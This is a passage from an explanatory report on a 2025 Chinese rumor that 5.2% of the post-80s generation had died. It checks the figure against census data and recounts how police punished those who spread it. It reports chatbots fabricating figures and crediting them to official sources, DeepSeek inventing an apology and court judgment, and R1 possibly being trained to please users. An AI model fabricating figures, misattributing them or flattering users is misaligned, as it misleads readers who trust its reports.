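# The 2025 rumor that 5.2% of China's post-80s generation had died

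## What did the rumor claim, and did it come from an AI?

In February 2025, posts spread across the Chinese internet falsely claiming that the death rate of the country's "post-80s" generation had passed 5.2% by the end of 2024. They claimed that one in every twenty members of the generation was already dead, and that they were dying faster than people born in the 1970s. The post-80s generation (80后) means people born from 1980 to 1989, who were aged 35 to 44 at the end of 2024. The posts cited China's seventh national population census, which the government took on 1 November 2020. A fact-checking service in Shanghai refuted the claim on 18 February, and Li Ting, a demographer at Renmin University of China, concluded that it probably came from a conversation with an AI chatbot. Police later detained three people, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator,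 listed the episode among its model cases of AI-generated rumor.

The posts called "one in twenty has died" a death rate, but it is a cumulative share of deaths. China's National Bureau of Statistics defines a death rate as the number of deaths in a period, usually one year, divided by the average population in that period, and statisticians give it per thousand. The cumulative share is the proportion of everyone born in a given period who has died by a given date. If one person in a thousand dies each year, the death rate is 1 per thousand, but after forty years the cumulative share is about 4%.

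### The spread in February 2025

The figure first appeared on several self-media accounts (自媒体), according to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025). Individuals or small firms run these accounts to attract readers and earn advertising income. Many are on WeChat, a messaging app that is also one of the main places people in China read articles. The reporter who wrote the Shanghai fact-check searched WeChat for "post-80s death rate" and found many self-media articles quoting the number. Most credited it to "authoritative data" from the 2020 census.

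A widely shared graphic gave a total number of births for the generation, with 212 million people still living and 11 million dead. The articles used these figures to calculate a survival rate of 94.8%, and so a death rate of 5.2%. Zhang Ni (张尼, 2025) pointed out in *“80后死亡率”为何出现误导数据*, for China News Service, that neither the 212 million nor the 11 million has an official source. But the graphic looked like a summary of a real table, and a reader in a hurry had little reason to suspect that there wasn't one.

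Many accounts soon moved from citing the number to airing a grievance. They called the post-80s "a generation overdrawn by the times" and "the cursed golden generation", and wrote as if the statistic confirmed what their readers already felt about their lives. Zhang described people of that age as badly frightened. Reporters described an uproar and a great many articles but gave no counts of views or shares, so the size of the audience is unknown.

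When the fact-check's reporter ran the WeChat search, the app's own AI search feature also gave the 5.2% figure. Someone who doubted the claim and looked it up there would have found what seemed to be independent confirmation, although the feature was presumably drawing on the articles that had alarmed them.

### The evidence for an AI origin

The AI explanation began with Li Ting, who argued in her own article that the figure had very probably started in a conversation with an AI. According to *Oversight of AI-generated content urged amid misuse* (Zhao and Xu, 2025), in the newspaper China Daily, she said the same to the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) and guessed that the AI might have confused the cumulative mortality rate with the annual one.

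The Shanghai fact-check credits Li with the tracing. It adds that the AI's answer came with notes warning that the data had limits and that parts of the result were indirect inferences and estimates. The posts left out these warnings and added a terrifying headline.

This detail is probably the best evidence there is that a real chatbot exchange lay behind the claim, because it would be hard to describe the caveats without having seen the conversation or a copy of it. Still, neither the fact-check nor Li's interview with Zhang reproduces the exchange, so an outsider cannot see what the user asked, how the chatbot worded its answer, or whether the 5.2% figure came from the chatbot or the user.

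Several other authorities soon repeated the explanation. CCTV spoke of a likely "AI computation error", in Sixth Tone's translation. Liu Wei (刘伟, 2025), who directs a human-machine interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, discussed the rumor in *从技术到伦理,破解AI“说谎”难题*, an opinion piece for the Global Times. He wrote that the figure in all likelihood came from an AI, which might have miscalculated while answering a question, and that self-media accounts then spread it. As far as the published record shows, these accounts all trace back to one demographer, Li, who stated her judgment as a probability, so they are not separate confirmations. CCTV had interviewed her, the Shanghai service cited her, and Liu offered no evidence of his own.

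When the CAC published its model cases later in 2025, the "probably" of the February reports was gone. Sixth Tone reported that investigations had found this rumor and two others to be fabrications made with the help of AI. The police may well have had better evidence than Li did, since they had identified three people as the rumor's origin, and a phone or chat history could quickly show whether they had used AI. But the published account does not mention which tool any of the three used or what they asked it, so the public has no more to check than it did in February.

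The 5.2% figure doesn't show whether the rumor came from an AI either, since anyone can subtract 94.8 from 100 and call the result a death rate. Li told Zhang that most non-specialists cannot tell a death rate from the probability or proportion of dying. Dubious death statistics also circulate repeatedly. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) examined a viral claim that half of Chinese men die before the age of 68 and could trace it to no official or credible source. In September 2026, a near copy of the post-80s rumor claimed that people born in the 1990s had a survival rate "below 85%". An article carried by China.com (中华网), *90后存活率85%？3000万人没了？普查数据不是这么说的* (2026), blamed both AI "hallucination", without naming a model, and a gross misreading of census data, which a person could make without AI.

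Chatbots do make this sort of error. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and one kind is a calculation that the model made itself but attributes to an official body. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how AI systems with web search cite their sources, includes a very similar case. OpenAI's GPT-5 was asked about the claim that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. It answered that if "significant" meant death only, about 99.4% did not die, and it cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC page was real and relevant, and its estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths do give 99.4%. But the page doesn't contain that percentage. The model had calculated it and credited the CDC. The post-80s figure resembles this error, with the 2020 census credited instead of the CDC, but its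 inputs were also wrong.

A sound method can also produce a wrong answer if its input is wrong. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a University of Hong Kong test of 37 Chinese and American models by Jiang, Lu and colleagues (蒋镇辉, 鲁艺), gives the example of a model asked for the weekday of the 2020 Spring Festival. The model took the date to be 4 February, applied a standard calendar formula and answered Tuesday. That was the correct weekday for 4 February, so checking the calculation alone would not have revealed that the festival fell on a Saturday in January.

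Li offered Zhang what she called a personal conjecture about why a chatbot would get mortality wrong. Many academic journals are closed, she said, so models have trouble learning from them and often make up papers when a user asks for specialist literature. Everyday writing also contains little about demography, and much of what it does contain uses "death rate" and "proportion dead" interchangeably, so a model trained on it would reproduce the error.

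The part about loose terms fits the rumor well, since the posts make that mistake. The part about closed journals explains less, because the statistics bureau defines the death rate on its public website and Li herself refuted the 5.2% from published statistics, so nobody needed a subscription to get this right. Liu suggests instead that models cannot distinguish outdated information from current fact because their training data lag behind the world. That might explain why the rumor cited a 2020 census for a claim about the end of 2024. These explanations are about chatbots in general, though, and nobody has tested them on the conversation in question.

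Liu also recommended that models state their confidence, for example by saying they are 90% sure that a figure comes from 2024 statistics. If the Shanghai fact-check is right about the caveats, the chatbot had already done something similar, and it didn't stop the rumor. In that case, "hallucination" may be the wrong word for the chatbot's answer, since an estimate labeled as an estimate is not quite a false statement presented as fact. That description better fits the posts, which presented the estimate as a census finding and were written, or at least published, by people.

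### Was it DeepSeek?

No report found so far names the model, but DeepSeek was an obvious candidate for readers in February 2025. The Chinese company had released its reasoning model R1 the month before, and it was already widely used in China. TechNode reported that topics such as DeepSeek's list of China's most livable cities trended on social media, and a district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI digital employees" built on its models. The Shanghai fact-check ends with advice about keeping a clear head, which it attributes to an AI that had "recently exploded in popularity". Most readers would have thought of DeepSeek, but the fact-check mentions that AI only as the source of the advice and doesn't link it to the rumor.

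DeepSeek was also known for making things up. In January, Fortune reported researchers' warnings in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025). TechNode described a user who asked Tiger Brokers' DeepSeek-based analysis tool about Alibaba, was surprised by the revenue shares it gave, and found from Alibaba's financial reports that the AI had invented them. *DeepSeek与AI幻觉*, a Tsinghua University report from that February (Shen Yang and Zhang Jiacheng, 沈阳, 张家铖, 2025), opened with DeepSeek's answer to a request for examples of its use in finance. One example was an unnamed leading bank that had supposedly cut its bad-loan ratio by 4.2 percentage points. A hashtag about how to stop DeepSeek from fabricating references also trended, according to *DeepSeek“乱编”坑惨大学生* (Huanqiu, 环球网).

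People were also using DeepSeek to write for clicks, which is the business of self-media accounts. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Sparks Job Displacement Fears Among Chinese Humanities Graduates* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists a Taiwanese news story of 24 February about DeepSeek producing, within seconds, the kind of article that draws 100,000 views.

Nothing in this material connects DeepSeek to the 5.2% figure, though it is a reasonable first guess. Tencent, which owns WeChat, began testing DeepSeek's R1 in the app's search in the middle of that month, so R1 may have written the answer that the Shanghai reporter saw, though the reporter did not identify the model. But the articles were already circulating by then, so even if R1 did write the answer, that would help explain how the rumor spread and reveal little about who or what started it.

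Hallucination scores probably add little to the case that the rumor came from an AI. On a widely cited benchmark by the American company Vectara, R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% in early 2025, against 3.9% for DeepSeek's conventional model, V3. TechNode attributed the gap to R1's training, which it thought rewarded answers that please the user, and to long chains of reasoning that give errors more room. Newer models have long since replaced both. The benchmark tests only whether a model's summary of a short document contains anything the document does not support. The person who asked about deaths among the post-80s was more likely asking a chatbot for facts than for a summary.

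The same models score quite differently on other tests. *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark with questions designed to provoke hallucinations, measured an average rate of 17.52% for V3, more than four times its Vectara rate. Its questions come from 1,399 encyclopedia entries on topics such as celebrities, biology and culture, so it too is weak evidence of how the models handle population statistics.

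The Hong Kong test is more useful here because it separates two kinds of failure. Jiang and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100, with higher scores for fewer hallucinations, separately for factual accuracy and for faithfulness to the user's instructions and text. Overall, GPT-5 came first with 86, while V3 scored 65 and R1 scored 60. R1 scored well below V3 on faithfulness (68 against 80), which agrees with Vectara's result, but slightly above it on factual accuracy (52 against 49). Across all 37 models, the researchers found no support for the idea that reasoning models hallucinate more.

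The Chinese models in that test scored between 19 and 60 on facts, and R1 was among the better ones. Some of them came out after the rumor, so they could not have been its source. Still, a made-up statistic is poor evidence that DeepSeek in particular was the source, because almost any chatbot that a Chinese user might have opened in February 2025 could have produced one.

### The false apology to Wang Yibo

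The evidence of an AI origin is firmer in another case, from July 2025. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo for linking him to a criminal case, but the company had issued no apology. Its chatbot had generated the text, along with a reference to a nonexistent court judgment, and news outlets mistook this for a company statement. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* collects dozens of reports, nearly all from 4 July. Its summaries of them are AI-generated, so the finer details may be unreliable, but they agree on this outline.

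The reports agree less on who was to blame. Some treat the apology as simply a hallucination, while others say fans coaxed the chatbot into apologizing or fed it false material. One report, from the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), describes a loop in which an AI invents a story, the media repeat it and other AI systems pick it up from the media. The newspaper also says 13,800 yuan was enough to buy a place in chatbots' recommendations. The WeChat search result in February looks like a small example of this loop.

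People treated a chatbot's output as census data in February and as the company's own statement in July. Outsiders could check more in July, when journalists had the text of the apology, knew which chatbot it came from, and could search for the court judgment, which they didn't find. No equivalent text has surfaced for the 5.2% figure.

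## How was the 5.2% figure reached, and what do the data show?

The rumor's own numbers don't quite give 5.2%. The graphic listed 223 million births and 212 million people still living, which means 4.9% had died, or 5.0% using the less rounded figure of 223.16 million births. A survival rate of 94.8% would mean about 211.6 million living and 11.6 million dead. The usual rounding of 11.6 million is 12 million, but the graphic gave 11 million, so whoever made it either cut off the decimals or took the percentage from somewhere else.

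The calculation's inputs were more flawed than its arithmetic. *“每20个80后就有1人去世”？这是谣言！* (2025), a newspaper reprint of a Shanghai fact-check, traces the 223 million to the 2020 census, where it is the number of people aged 30 to 39. The census counted living people, so this figure cannot be a count of births. A census taken in 2020 also cannot show how many people had died by the end of 2024.

Multiplying the official population totals and birth rates reproduced in *Research on Sex Structure and Sex Ratio at Birth* (Wang, 2020) gives about 222.5 million births from 1980 to 1989, which also rounds to 223 million. The fact-check does not mention this. The graphic's label may therefore have been roughly right, either by luck or because the number came from birth statistics, but the 212 million figure still has no source.

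### The annual death rate

The census yearbook records 193,517 deaths at ages 30 to 39 between 1 November 2019 and 31 October 2020. Strictly, the divisor should be the year's average population, but with so few deaths the census count is a good enough substitute:

193,517 ÷ 223.16 million = 0.87 per thousand

The rumor's "death rate" of 5.2% is 52 per thousand, about 60 times as high. China Daily's *Population 2022* (2023) gives 7.37 per thousand for the whole country in 2022, including old people. Death rates don't get close to 52 per thousand until people reach their late seventies. Wang's tables for the 2010 census give rates of 59 per thousand for men and 41 for women aged 75 to 79.

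The age group does not exactly match the post-80s generation, but the difference hardly affects the rate. People aged 30 to 39 on census day were born between November 1980 and October 1990, so the count leaves out most people born in 1980 and includes most born in 1990.

Missing deaths matter more, because households leave out some deaths when census takers ask who died in the past year. In a study they had just published, *五普以来中国及其分地区死亡漏报模式变迁* (李婷, 闫誉腾, 支雅婷, 2025), Li Ting and two colleagues estimated that the 2020 census missed 26.18% of adult deaths, up from 5.28% in 2000. They linked the missed adult deaths to migration within China, which can lead a family to report a death somewhere other than where the person lived.

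The 26% figure for missed deaths is most likely a share of all deaths rather than of recorded deaths, a distinction that affects the correction. The study's estimate of missed deaths is 2,230 per 100,000 adults. The true risk of dying during adult life would therefore be about 85 per thousand if these are 26.18% of all deaths, or about 107 if they are 26.18% of recorded deaths. In UN-based estimates reproduced in IndexMundi's *China - Mortality rate*, the risk of dying between 15 and 60 in 2020 was 59 per thousand for women and 91 for men, which fits the first result better.

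The corrected number of deaths is 193,517 ÷ 0.7382, or about 262,000, which raises the death rate to 1.17 per thousand. The rumor's rate of 52 per thousand is still 44 times as high. (The other reading gives a corrected death rate of 1.09.) The correction is an average for all adults under 60 and may be too high or too low for people in their thirties, but no plausible error in it would account for the difference. For the rumor's figure to be a true annual rate, the census would have had to miss 98% of the deaths in this age group.

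### Could the deaths have come after the census?

Even if 5.2% is read as the share who died between November 2020 and the end of 2024, rather than as an annual rate, it is far higher than the census data suggest. It would mean that about 11.6 million of the 223 million post-80s people alive in November 2020 died within four years and two months. That is about 2.8 million a year, 14 times the recorded number for 2019–20 and more than ten times the corrected one. China had 10.41 million deaths at all ages in 2022, so people in their thirties or early forties would have accounted for more than a quarter of them. The corrected census figure suggests 2% or 3%.

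COVID-19 is the obvious possible cause of a sudden rise in deaths, since China dropped most of its restrictions in late 2022 and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (2025), a study from the Catholic University of Louvain, examined the official yearly sample surveys, which count deaths from each November to the following October. Mortality at ages 31 to 40 was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2021. It rose in 2023, the survey year that includes the winter outbreak, and among women of that age it exceeded the 2015–19 average.

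Deaths in this age group may have risen, but by far less than the rumor claims. The study estimates 1.15 million more deaths in 2022, and 1.98 million more in 2023, than 2021's death rates would have produced. These figures cover all ages, and most of the extra deaths in 2022 were among people over 60. Even if all 3.1 million extra deaths had been among the post-80s generation, adding the generation's expected deaths, about a million, would still leave the total more than seven million short of the rumor's figure.

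The surveys are weak evidence about small changes. In most years they cover about one person in a thousand, including roughly 220,000 people in their thirties, with perhaps 200 deaths among them, so part of any rise or fall at that age will be chance. The 2021 baseline also looks suspiciously low, with age-adjusted deaths about a third below those of 2019, but a baseline that is too low would exaggerate the later excess, which favors the rumor. The data stop in October 2023, leaving fourteen months unexamined, though seven million extra deaths among people of about 40 would have been hard to overlook.

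### Li Ting's two methods

According to the Shanghai fact-check, Li described two ways to measure mortality from a census and applied both to published statistics.

One method follows the same people from census to census. The post-80s were aged roughly 0 to 9 in 1990 and 30 to 39 in 2020, so dividing the 2020 count by the 1990 count gives the proportion who survived. The fact-check inverts this fraction. Turning the proportion into a death rate takes more data and a lot of work. The other method, used in the calculation above, counts the deaths that households report for the year before the census.

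Each method has weaknesses. Following a generation between censuses works only if both counts are accurate, and counts often weren't accurate before 2020, when census takers began linking records to ID numbers. Early censuses missed many small children, and when those children are counted in a later census, the generation seems to have lost fewer people than it did. The 2010 census counted many migrant workers twice, once at home and once where they worked, which inflated the number of young adults. Household reports cover only one year and leave out some deaths.

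The first method can also be tried with a later starting point. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Population Grouped by Age and Sex* shows 228.4 million people aged 10 to 19 in the 2000 census. Twenty years later, the same group, then aged 30 to 39, numbered 223.16 million, or 2.3% fewer. The average loss was about 1.2 per thousand a year, close to the corrected death rate for 2020. The agreement is partly luck, because an error of 1% in either census would change the loss by nearly half, and the method counts emigrants as dead. Even so, a 2.3% loss over twenty years is very hard to reconcile with a 5% loss over the next four.

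Li concluded that both methods, though flawed, show that the post-80s generation's mortality is far below 5.2% and that its survival rate is higher than that of the post-70s. The rumor had claimed that the post-70s had the higher survival rate. She told Zhang that life expectancy in China has been rising steadily, and that a group this large would not have a higher death rate than the previous one without some special event.

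The recorded death rates of people in their thirties are consistent with her account. For people born in the 1960s, the rate in the 2000 census was about 1.5 per thousand, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Death Population by Age and Sex*. The rate was about 1.0 for the post-70s in 2010, according to Wang's tables, and 0.87 for the post-80s in 2020.

The last step is less certain than it looks because census takers also missed more adult deaths over time. With the 26% correction, the post-80s rate becomes 1.17. If the 2010 census missed less than about 15% of adult deaths, the post-70s would have had a slightly lower death rate at the same age. Li and Mi (2022) modeled under-reporting in Chinese censuses and surveys since 1982 and found that it went through distinct phases, so a correction for one census can't be assumed to apply to another. The UN-based series shows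 adult mortality falling between 2010 and 2020, from 75 to 59 per thousand for women and from 111 to 91 for men, but it comes from a 2019 revision, so its 2020 figures are projections.

Counting from birth, a larger share of people born in the 1970s than of those born in the 1980s has died, because more of them died in early childhood. The UN estimates that an average of 8.8% of children born in the 1970s died before age five, compared with 5.6% of those born in the 1980s. Differences in adult mortality are far too small to reverse this gap of about three percentage points.

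### How many have died since birth?

The 5.6% figure means that "one in twenty of the post-80s has died" may be literally true. Read literally, the claim includes everyone born in the 1980s, even those who died as babies, and by the UN estimates more than one in twenty had died before starting school.

Neither the fact-check nor Zhang's article calculates what share of the generation has died since birth. This report's rough estimate, below, combines published figures for successive periods of the generation's life. Each percentage is a share of those still alive at the start of the period.

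| Period | Share who died | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to fifth birthday | 5.6% | UN estimates, average for 1980–89 |
| Age 5 to the 2000 census | 0.5% | Death rates at ages 5 to 14 in the 2000 census |
| 2000 census to 2020 census | 1.2% to 2.3% | Low: recorded death rates. High: fall in the census counts |
| 2020 census to end of 2024 | 0.4% to 0.6% | Low: recorded 2020 rate. High: corrected for missed deaths and aging |

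Together these give a share of between 7.6% and 8.8%, or roughly one in twelve, of everyone born in the 1980s who has since died. With about 222.5 million births, that would be some 18 million deaths, more than 12 million of them before age five. The rumor's 5.2% is therefore probably too low for the whole birth cohort.

The result depends mostly on the first row. The total stays below 5.2% only if no more than about 32 children per thousand died before the age of five. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for China*, a more recently updated World Bank series, averages 44 deaths per thousand births in the 1980s for the first year of life alone. IndexMundi's *China - Child and infant mortality* reproduces UN estimates that add up to 13.2 million deaths of children under five between 1980 and 1989. Some of those children were born in the late 1970s, and some post-80s children died in the early 1990s,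 but the sum still exceeds the 11 million deaths at all ages that the graphic gave for the generation.

Other estimates of child mortality are higher. *National and subnational all-cause and cause-specific child mortality in China, 1996–2015* cites a UN figure of 53.8 per thousand for 1990. *Social, economic, political and health system and program determinants of child mortality* uses a nationwide Chinese survey of that year, which found 64.6. If the UN estimates for the 1980s were too low by the same proportion, the cumulative share would be about 9%.

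Infant mortality also differed widely between provinces, which a national average does not show. *Health Inequalities during 20 Years of Rapid Economic Development in China (1980-2000)* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 1981 about 20 of every thousand babies born in Shanghai died before their first birthday, compared with nearly 80 in Yunnan, in the southwest.

The simpler method of subtracting the census count from the number of births gives an impossibly low death rate. Official birth rates imply about 227.6 million births between November 1980 and October 1990, when people aged 30 to 39 in the 2020 census were born. The census counted 223.16 million people in that age group, which would mean only 2% had died, less than half of what infant mortality alone would produce. The official figures most likely missed births. China Daily's *Estimates of yearly data cause of gaps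 with census figures* describes the same problem with younger children. The 2020 census found 253 million people under 15, but the yearly statistics had recorded only 239 million births in the previous 15 years.

None of this makes the rumor true, because the posts claimed that people in their thirties and early forties were dying at a frightening rate, while the deaths that bring the share above 5% are mostly those of babies and small children thirty or forty years ago. Of the post-80s who were alive at the 2000 census, when they were in their teens or about to be, between 1.6% and 2.9% had died by the end of 2024. As far as anyone can tell from the graphic, which gives two numbers without sources, the posts did not reach 5.2% by counting infant deaths.

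Li's statement that mortality is "far below" 5.2% is correct for the annual death rate, which is about 0.1%. It is also correct for the losses her first method measures, because that method starts from the children counted in 1990, after most of the generation's infant deaths. It is probably wrong for the share of everyone born in the 1980s who has died. The fact-check does not distinguish between these measures, so a reader could easily conclude that far fewer than one in twenty had died since birth.

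## Who was punished, and on what legal ground?

The authorities first responded with corrections, and news of the punishments came four months later. China News Service ran Zhang's interview with Li Ting on 18 February 2025, the same day as the Shanghai fact-check, and CCTV's report followed. In the article, Zhang does not name anyone behind the posts or mention a police inquiry.

The punishments became public in June, around the time of the China Internet Civilization Conference, a government event in Hefei, in eastern China. 网易's *2025年中国网络文明大会将聚焦前沿热点、关注青年网民* (2025) gave the dates in May as 10 and 11 June and listed AI governance and misinformation among the main topics. Sixth Tone reported that the CAC and the China Association for Science and Technology released a batch of model cases there. MLex's *China unveils typical cases of cross-agency efforts to combat AI-generated rumors* (2025)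 identifies the issuers more precisely as the association and a CAC-affiliated center that takes reports of illegal and harmful content. It also lists the kinds of rumor in the batch, and one of them, made-up data that looks like a professional report, presumably covers the 5.2% figure.

A model case (典型案例) is a short official account of an offense and its punishment, published as a warning. It gives only the authorities' version and, unlike a precedent, does not bind courts. The CAC often issues model cases alongside a crackdown. China Media Project's *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (2023) describes a notice that announced eight such cases and the closure of 1,660 accounts.

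Police traced the rumor to three internet users, surnamed Xia, Yin and Zhu, and detained them. Six other people who had spread it received warnings. Sixth Tone's account doesn't give the place, date or length of the detentions, or the legal provision that the police used. It also doesn't explain whether the three originated the number together or published it separately.

### What the law forbids

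China's public security law allows police to detain people for minor offenses without a trial, a penalty called administrative detention. In February 2025, Article 25 of that law covered spreading rumors, falsely reporting a danger, an epidemic or a police alert, and "deliberately" disturbing public order by other means. More serious conduct falls under the Criminal Law, and prosecutors have to take those cases to court.

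| Type of case | Penalty in February 2025 | Penalty since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor offense, lighter circumstances | Up to 5 days' detention, or a fine of up to 500 yuan | Up to 5 days' detention, or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Minor offense, ordinary circumstances | 5 to 10 days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 500 yuan | 5 to 10 days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
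| Crime of spreading false information that seriously disrupts social order | Up to 3 years in prison | Unchanged |
| The same crime, with serious consequences | 3 to 7 years in prison | Unchanged |

The 2026 column reflects a revision of the public security law that China's legislature passed in June 2025. The rule on rumors is now in Article 29, which 新京报's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (2026) quotes in full. The revision doubled the fine, added false reports of disasters to the list of offenses, and put the word "deliberately" directly before "spreading rumors". The word came later in the old sentence, so police could read it as applying only to the last item on the list. The new wording makes that reading much harder, but it was not yet in force when Xia, Yin and Zhu were punished.

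The crime in the last two rows, under Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law, covers only false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters or police alerts. A wrong death rate doesn't fit any of these well. The accused must also have invented the information and spread it, or spread it knowing that it was false.

Prosecutors can also bring a more loosely defined charge, breach of the peace (寻衅滋事, literally "picking quarrels and provoking trouble"), which normally carries up to five years in prison. In 2013 China's highest court and prosecuting office issued an interpretation that extended it to online rumors.

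No report mentions a criminal charge or a trial over the 5.2% figure, so the three detentions were most likely administrative and lasted ten days at most. According to Newsgd's *Chinese netizen detained for fabricating link*, police in Qinghai province used administrative detention for a similar offense, in which someone had linked AI-generated pictures of a buried boy to an earthquake in Tibet. The legal basis for the six warnings is less clear, because Article 25 provided only for detention and fines. They were either a reduced penalty or an informal reprimand.

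### The Guangzhou, Jinan and Shaoxing cases

Two of the other model cases that Sixth Tone describes also involved AI-written text. In one, a group in Sichuan province led by someone surnamed Yang distorted news from the southern city of Guangzhou, which had restricted electric bicycles in December 2023 to make its roads safer. The group's articles claimed that Guangzhou would be the first city in China to ban food delivery, and delivery workers feared for their jobs. The group had recruited part-time workers to produce such articles in bulk, and it came under criminal investigation. Sixth Tone doesn't report the charge or the outcome. A false story about city policy is not one of the four kinds of false information in Article 291-1, so the investigation was presumably for another offense, such as breach of the peace.

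In the other story, from 2024, officials in Jinan threatened to fine a 65-year-old woman more than 1.4 million yuan (about $195,000) for selling fruit without a license. Local regulators and police found no such case. A media company in Changsha had made the story up with AI tools to attract clicks, and police detained two of its employees for three days. Three days is within the range for lighter circumstances, even though the story was invented for commercial gain and had angered many people.

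The heaviest sentences came from a case that Sixth Tone calls related. In May 2023 a media company used AI to make a video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province. Two people surnamed Zhang and Chen each received 13 months in prison. The police concluded that the two had made the video to go viral and earn money, and found that the company had produced several others. Sixth Tone doesn't name the charge or the court, but Article 291-1 would fit, because the fire was an invented disaster and 13 months is within the article's three-year limit.

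Inventing a disaster does not always lead to a criminal case. According to a list that the police ministry published in November 2026, one person faced criminal proceedings for faking a video of a glass bridge collapsing at Zhangjiajie. Another received only an administrative penalty for falsely claiming that a norovirus outbreak was closing schools in four provinces, although an epidemic is also one of the four kinds. The list includes no explanation for the difference, which may have depended on how far each story spread or how much alarm it caused.

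The post-80s rumor differs from all of these cases because a person who asks a chatbot how many of the post-80s have died, and gets a number, may well believe it. Nobody at the Changsha company could have believed the fruit seller was real, and nobody who generates a video of a fire thinks the fire is real.

### Did anyone intend to deceive?

The CAC's explanation of the case mostly describes carelessness. According to the document that Sixth Tone quotes, a model's output may be flawed because of insufficient training data and unreliable sources, and people who rely on it "without verification" risk amplifying falsehoods. But the offense is deliberately disturbing public order, which is different from failing to check a number. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Sixth Tone's statement that investigators found the rumor to be a fabrication, since someone who repeats a wrong answer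 in good faith hasn't fabricated anything.

The intent can't have come from the chatbot either. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's Misinformation Review, argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation because the systems that produce them have no intent to deceive. The police therefore had to find the intent in Xia, Yin and Zhu, but the public doesn't know what each of them did. Making up the 5.2% and crediting the census would be lying, while copying the number from another account and believing it would be careless. The Shanghai fact-check suggests something in between, because whoever wrote the posts left out the chatbot's warnings.

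That version seems the most likely, and it would probably have been enough for the police. A person who cuts the warnings from an estimate and calls the result census data knows that the number is weaker than it looks. Even if that person wanted readers rather than disorder, Chinese law also counts it as intent when people foresee a harmful result and let it happen. Someone who told millions of people in their thirties and forties that their generation was dying off could foresee some alarm. The burden of proof on this point may also have fallen on the accused, because China's general law on administrative penalties has, since 2021, spared people who can show that they were not at fault.

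Police notices often don't distinguish between lying and failing to check. *“湖北鄂州快递员被罚款100元后结束生命”不实* (2026), a bulletin from the national rumor-refutation service 全国网络辟谣, includes a case from Huoshan county in Anhui. Under a video of a reservoir releasing water during a typhoon, someone surnamed Yuan commented that many people were said to have died there. The police punished Yuan for deliberately making up false information without verification. These accusations conflict, because a person who makes something up has nothing to verify. In the bulletin's lead item, internet regulators only lectured the person who wrote a false story about a courier's suicide and ordered the post deleted.

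The same service's *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”* (2026) addresses people who merely forward rumors. It cites a police warning that those who spread a falsehood on a large scale are liable if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. "Should have known" sounds like negligence, which neither Article 29 nor Article 291-1 mentions. But Chinese lawyers also use the phrase for knowledge inferred from the circumstances, and on that reading the warning is closer to the law.

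The best-known argument against punishing people for unverified statements comes from Wuhan. In early January 2020, according to Poynter's *China arrested 8 for spreading ‘hoaxes’*, police there announced that they had punished eight people for posting or forwarding false information "without verification" about an illness that turned out to be COVID-19. Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) describes the reprimand that Li Wenliang, a doctor who had tried to raise the alarm, had to sign at a police station on 3 January. He later died of the disease, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologized. Li could not have verified a new epidemic alone, and a rule that made him wait for official confirmation would have silenced him when his warning was most useful. The people who posted the post-80s claim had less excuse, because the census tables were public.

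### What courts have punished

Li and Hallin (2024), in *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment*, studied how courts used the 2013 interpretation. They collected 554 judgments from a Chinese legal database, dated between September 2013, when the interpretation took effect, and the end of 2021. Of these, 256 were defamation cases brought by private citizens, 72 were defamation cases brought by the state, and 226 were breach-of-the-peace cases. For each judgment, they recorded who the victim was, what the defendant had published, the verdict, and the court's reasons.

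Courts convicted in 98.7% of breach-of-the-peace cases, 84.7% of defamation cases brought by the state, and 30% of those brought privately. In the private cases, the conviction rate was 59% when the victim was a specific official and 17% when the victim was an ordinary citizen. In the breach-of-the-peace cases, 78.9% of the content concerned the government or its officials. Judges in these cases usually cited damage to social order and gave little weight to whether the statement was true. Li and Hallin conclude that courts treat stirred-up public feeling as a threat to order in itself, and that the prosecutions protect officials and discourage criticism.

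The high conviction rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants in state prosecutions of every kind. The gap between officials and ordinary citizens in private suits is more informative because prosecutors did not choose those cases, though officials may also have brought better evidence. Judges paid little attention to whether statements were true, which is less surprising given that some defendants had insulted leaders rather than made factual claims.

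The study also provides little direct evidence about Xia, Yin and Zhu, because it leaves out administrative detention and Article 291-1 and ends before chatbots came into wide use. Its closest equivalent to the post-80s rumor is a group of 25 breach-of-the-peace cases that concerned events or people of public interest and had no specific victim. Most of the defendants in that group were commercial promoters and streamers, much like the people behind the self-media accounts of 2025.

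Still, the criticism fits parts of the June 2025 release. According to MLex, the authorities objected to attempts to discredit urban management and market supervision agencies, which seems to refer to the story of the fruit seller. The post-80s posts were also partly a complaint about how the country had treated a generation. Nothing published shows that this influenced the police, but it is hard to rule out under a law that treats public feeling as disorder. The courts' lack of interest in whether a claim is true would also matter here, since "one in twenty has died" is probably an underestimate if deaths are counted from birth.

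### The authorities' case for punishment

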